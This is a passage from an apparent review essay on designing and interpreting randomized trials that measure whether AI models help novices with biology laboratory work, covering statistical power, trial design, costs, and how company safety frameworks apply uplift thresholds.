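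Records of each step help narrow down where the bottleneck is. Hong and colleagues had registered one intermediate milestone per task, but the milestones came so late in each procedure that they could hardly distinguish someone who made good early progress from someone who made none. Their later breakdown into 22 steps was more informative, and it showed the model group ahead at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the model group ahead at 16 of 17 steps. Both counts favor the model group, but the difference shows that the number of steps at which a group leads depends on how finely someone divides the work. Researchers should therefore define the steps before they see any results.

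Evaluations also need to record who had a chance to attempt each step. Virus production was open only to participants who had kept cells alive, and the RNA task opened at session 23 of 39. Participants could also choose among the available tasks. A low count at a late step can therefore mean that the step was hard, that few people reached it, or that they chose to work on something else.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked which materials people had used and showed that people can reach a step without doing it correctly. A future trial could record the materials used in every attempt, which would also show whether people changed a good plan after failing at the bench. Ideally, whoever classifies the plans wouldn't know which attempts succeeded, since they might be tempted to look harder for a mistake in a plan that failed. This work is slow. In his essay for METR, Luca Righetti lists problems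 that future trials still have to solve, including having to read hundreds of pages to find a model's wrong advice.

Even perfect records leave one problem, because people who find the right plan are probably better at the bench too. Random assignment can remove it. On a harmless standard task, researchers could give some participants a plan that specialists have already carried out successfully, so that only the execution is left. Combining this with access to AI makes four groups:

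| | Participants make their own plan | Participants receive a correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Ordinary novice performance | Bench work without AI |
| Internet and AI | Performance with AI on the whole task | Bench work with AI |

The difference between the two columns shows how much bad planning reduces success. If AI raises success only in the left column, it helped with the plan. If it raises success about equally in both, it helped with the lab work. For DNA assembly, the notebooks suggest that between 20% and 41% of model users would have succeeded with a correct plan. Groups of about 80, close to the size of those in 2025, could distinguish these two rates nine times in ten.

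Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with such a group. One weakness of the design is that people who are given a plan may be worse at fixing it when something goes wrong than people who worked it out themselves and learned why each step is there. The trial would then overstate bench skill as an obstacle. The reverse swap, in which a trained technician carries out the novices' plans, would help to check this. Any difference in results would then come from the plans, much as in the study of research ideas, where researchers carried out other people's proposals.

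### What a rare outcome can show

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the three core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, that gave 90% power. They expected roughly 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the model group to succeed, but only five and four did.

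Researchers often report effects on rare outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so 18.8% corresponds to odds of 0.188 / 0.812, or 0.23, and 40.4% to odds of 0.68. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, about 2.9. The internet group actually had a success rate of 6.6%. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 2 would mean a success rate of 12.3% with AI, and an odds ratio of 3 would mean 17.4%.

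At the observed success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The trial was designed to have 90% power to detect an effect almost as large as a tripling, so the drop to 73% came almost entirely from success being rarer than expected.

Small trials of rare outcomes tend to miss real effects and to overestimate the ones they detect. In this trial, the internet group had five successes, so the model group needed 13 for a statistically significant difference. If the model had doubled the odds of success, its group would have had nine or ten successes on average, and the trial would probably have missed the effect. Any significant result would have shown at least a 2.5-fold increase in the success rate, even if the true effect was smaller.

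A larger trial would help, but by the usual formula it would need about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as in 2025, to have 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. Another option is to measure a more common outcome. Just over half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, and at that rate the existing groups would detect an odds ratio of 2 about 65% of the time. Active Site gives this reason for looking at single tasks and steps, but acknowledges that they are less direct evidence about the whole project.

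The trial's null result is still strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a quarter of such novices to finish the core tasks in eight weeks. The 95% interval for the model group's completion rate is about 2% to 13%. The median forecaster had expected 27%, and if that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

The result constrains the ratio between the groups much less, because the internet group's true rate is uncertain too. The interval for that ratio goes up to 2.62, so AI might have doubled the success rate, for example from 3% to 6%. That difference would be too small to detect among a few dozen students, but in a large population of people attempting something dangerous, it would double the number who succeed.

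*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard sentence for reporting such findings, which states the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period and the effect with its interval. For this trial, the sentence would be roughly: "Among 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to mid-2025 models for eight weeks multiplied the rate of completing three core tasks by 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone." This wording makes clear that the result applies to mid-2025 models, not 2026 ones, and that it doesn't rule out a benefit from AI.

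The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold, P below 0.005, before anyone treats a new effect of AI as established. This reduces false discoveries, but it suits safety testing less well, because missing a real danger can do more harm than a false alarm. Even at the success rates Hong and colleagues had planned for, the stricter threshold would have cut the trial's power from 90% to about 65%. Reporting the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of a yes or no, as the guidelines also advise, avoids this problem.

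### Whom and what to test

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and nearly half were about misuse. Researchers can't recruit real attackers for misuse studies, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and constraints.

Novices are easier to study than experts because there are many of them and they start from a similar level. Experts differ so much that two small groups may be unequal from the start. A crossover design avoids this by having each expert do one task with AI and a matched task without it, with half of them using AI first. If experts' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, the crossover needs only a fifth as many people as a trial with separate groups (20 instead of 100, for example). This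 holds only if the two tasks are equally hard and people don't carry over what the model taught them. Someone who learns a better method from AI during the first task will still know it during the second, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

No one appears to have published a trial of AI uplift for trained biologists in the laboratory. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting such studies now, because the designs will take several attempts to get right. He considers studies of expert teams doing novel work essential for understanding unlikely but catastrophic misuse. Starting with routine, harmless procedures would still be sensible, because nobody yet knows whether AI saves a postdoctoral researcher any time on work they already do well.

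Evaluators also have to decide whether to test people using AI, AI alone, or both. In the written study by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. Testing people with AI measures what today's users get out of a model. Testing the model alone is quicker to repeat, and on written tasks it shows what users could get by simply trusting the answers. Running both tests gives an idea of how much more uplift users could get from the same model by changing their habits.

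Training has a similar effect. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that people who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Participants in the novice trial got four hours of training. Those with more previous experience of AI did not clearly benefit more from it in cell culture (P = 0.12), but this was a weak test on a single task. Another interviewee complained that people conflate users' current performance with AI with their performance a few years after a model's release. Safety decisions usually depend on the later performance, which a trial could estimate better by including a group that practises with the models for several weeks beforehand.

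Choosing a comparison group is getting harder as AI spreads into ordinary software. Four of the 76 people in the novice trial's internet group admitted to using AI tools occasionally. Excluding them did not change the results, but an internet without AI no longer resembles what most people use. Comparing each new model with the last one would be more realistic but also more dangerous, and one interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If five generations each raised the success rate by a fifth, each increase would look harmless, but together they would bring the rate to about two and a half times its starting level. Keeping one group without AI, though artificial, gives later studies a fixed baseline.

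Written tests of single steps are easier to repeat than physical trials of a whole project, but they can't show whether someone would finish the project. OpenAI's test of how well models read raw laboratory results, for example, can be rerun on every new model, and a low score points to a particular weakness. A physical trial can show whether someone would finish an experiment, but Romero-Severson and colleagues note that these studies can take months to plan and run. A trial also covers only the route its designers chose, and one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Written tests can cover many more routes, so a sensible programme uses them widely and checks a few of them against physical results.

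### Costs and timing

Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a laboratory trial. Righetti's proposal is roughly that companies keep testing each model with benchmarks, with independent trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still mean what people thought they did.

In his view, skilled staff are scarcer than money, particularly people who can run the operation. The novice trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark, but models now beat most benchmarks within months. Most of the trial's costs are fixed, so a dedicated team could repeat it with less effort.

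Two trials a year would still be slow. The 2025 trial started on 26 June, and its results came out nearly eight months later, on 18 February 2026. Unless the analysis gets faster, developers will have replaced the models in each trial by the time its results appear. Checking benchmarks against laboratory results also takes several comparisons. The only good one so far is between the written study and the novice trial, which used much the same models. One comparison isn't enough to tell whether a further rise in written scores would bring a similar rise in laboratory performance. Including an old model and a new one in the same trial would give two comparisons at once, provided each had enough users.

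The plan also assumes that a company can correct its mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Righetti accepts that his schedule doesn't work for downloadable models, or where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. Trials of the strongest closed models could still give some warning, since downloadable models tend to reach the same abilities later.

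Righetti thinks the filters that companies now use to block dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. He argues that companies should develop and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and should think in advance about which results would make them mandatory. Using filters early also gives developers time to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

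### How safety frameworks use the evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, review these in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They find that the frameworks largely require an uplift study to show the same things. The users must be non-experts, the model must give expert-level instruction, and its help must make success reliable. The uplift must also be "material", meaning statistically significant and large enough to matter.

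Amazon's team turned this into a rule and applied it to written plans by 527 non-experts. Some participants planned with a model from the start. Others planned without one, and some of them then revised their plans with a model's help. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. The team called the uplift material only if at least one rating improved by at least 10% of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The improvement also had to appear both in plans made with a model from the start and in the revisions.

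Specialists judged that the model gave expert-level instruction often enough to pass the study's threshold in all four areas, but the plans showed material uplift only in the radiological one. Expert-level instruction is therefore weak evidence of uplift by itself, because people may find equally useful information elsewhere or fail to use what the model tells them. Amazon retrained the model, strengthened its filters and tested again, and the new version stayed below the thresholds.

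The rule guards well against false alarms, but a model can also pass because the study was too small to detect a real effect. Each area had about 45 people per group. If each of the two comparisons had 80% power, the chance that both would detect a real effect could be as low as 60%, and the correction for multiple tests lowers it further. The retest has the same problem. The comparison of revised plans is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement may simply come from a second day's work. Also requiring uplift in the plans made from scratch reduces the effect of this flaw.

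As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody carried out the plans, and nobody could responsibly do so. The specialists' estimates of success are therefore forecasts, and expert forecasts about the novice trial were badly wrong. This is a reason to check such ratings against harmless laboratory tasks, where researchers can test whether highly rated plans work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers applying a different standard from Amazon's. Several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Uncertainty therefore favours caution under their standard, but release under Amazon's. The novice trial found no significant uplift but could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. On that evidence, a rule that requires proof of uplift would clear the 2025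 models, but a rule that requires developers to exclude a doubling would not.

Medicine has a standard way to handle this. Before a trial that aims to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, researchers state the largest difference they would accept, and the whole confidence interval has to fall below it. A safety framework could set a largest tolerable uplift in the same way, but this would require bigger studies. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of novices succeeded, a study would need around 500 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. For outcomes this rare, companies will probably have to rely partly on results from steps that novices complete more often, and explain openly how they extrapolate from those steps to the whole task.

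Outsiders often can't check that reasoning. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed said developers may not even report whether participants had a day or a week. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no developer's report met all the criteria of a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Evaluations now matter in law as well as in company policy. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires them for the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report on them publicly.

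Deciding beforehand what a result would mean makes it harder to explain away. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues did this for a future trial. They put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of the model group completed the core tasks, and at 1.3% if half did. These numbers are only opinions, but a company or regulator that recorded its own estimates before a trial would have to explain why it later interpreted the result differently.
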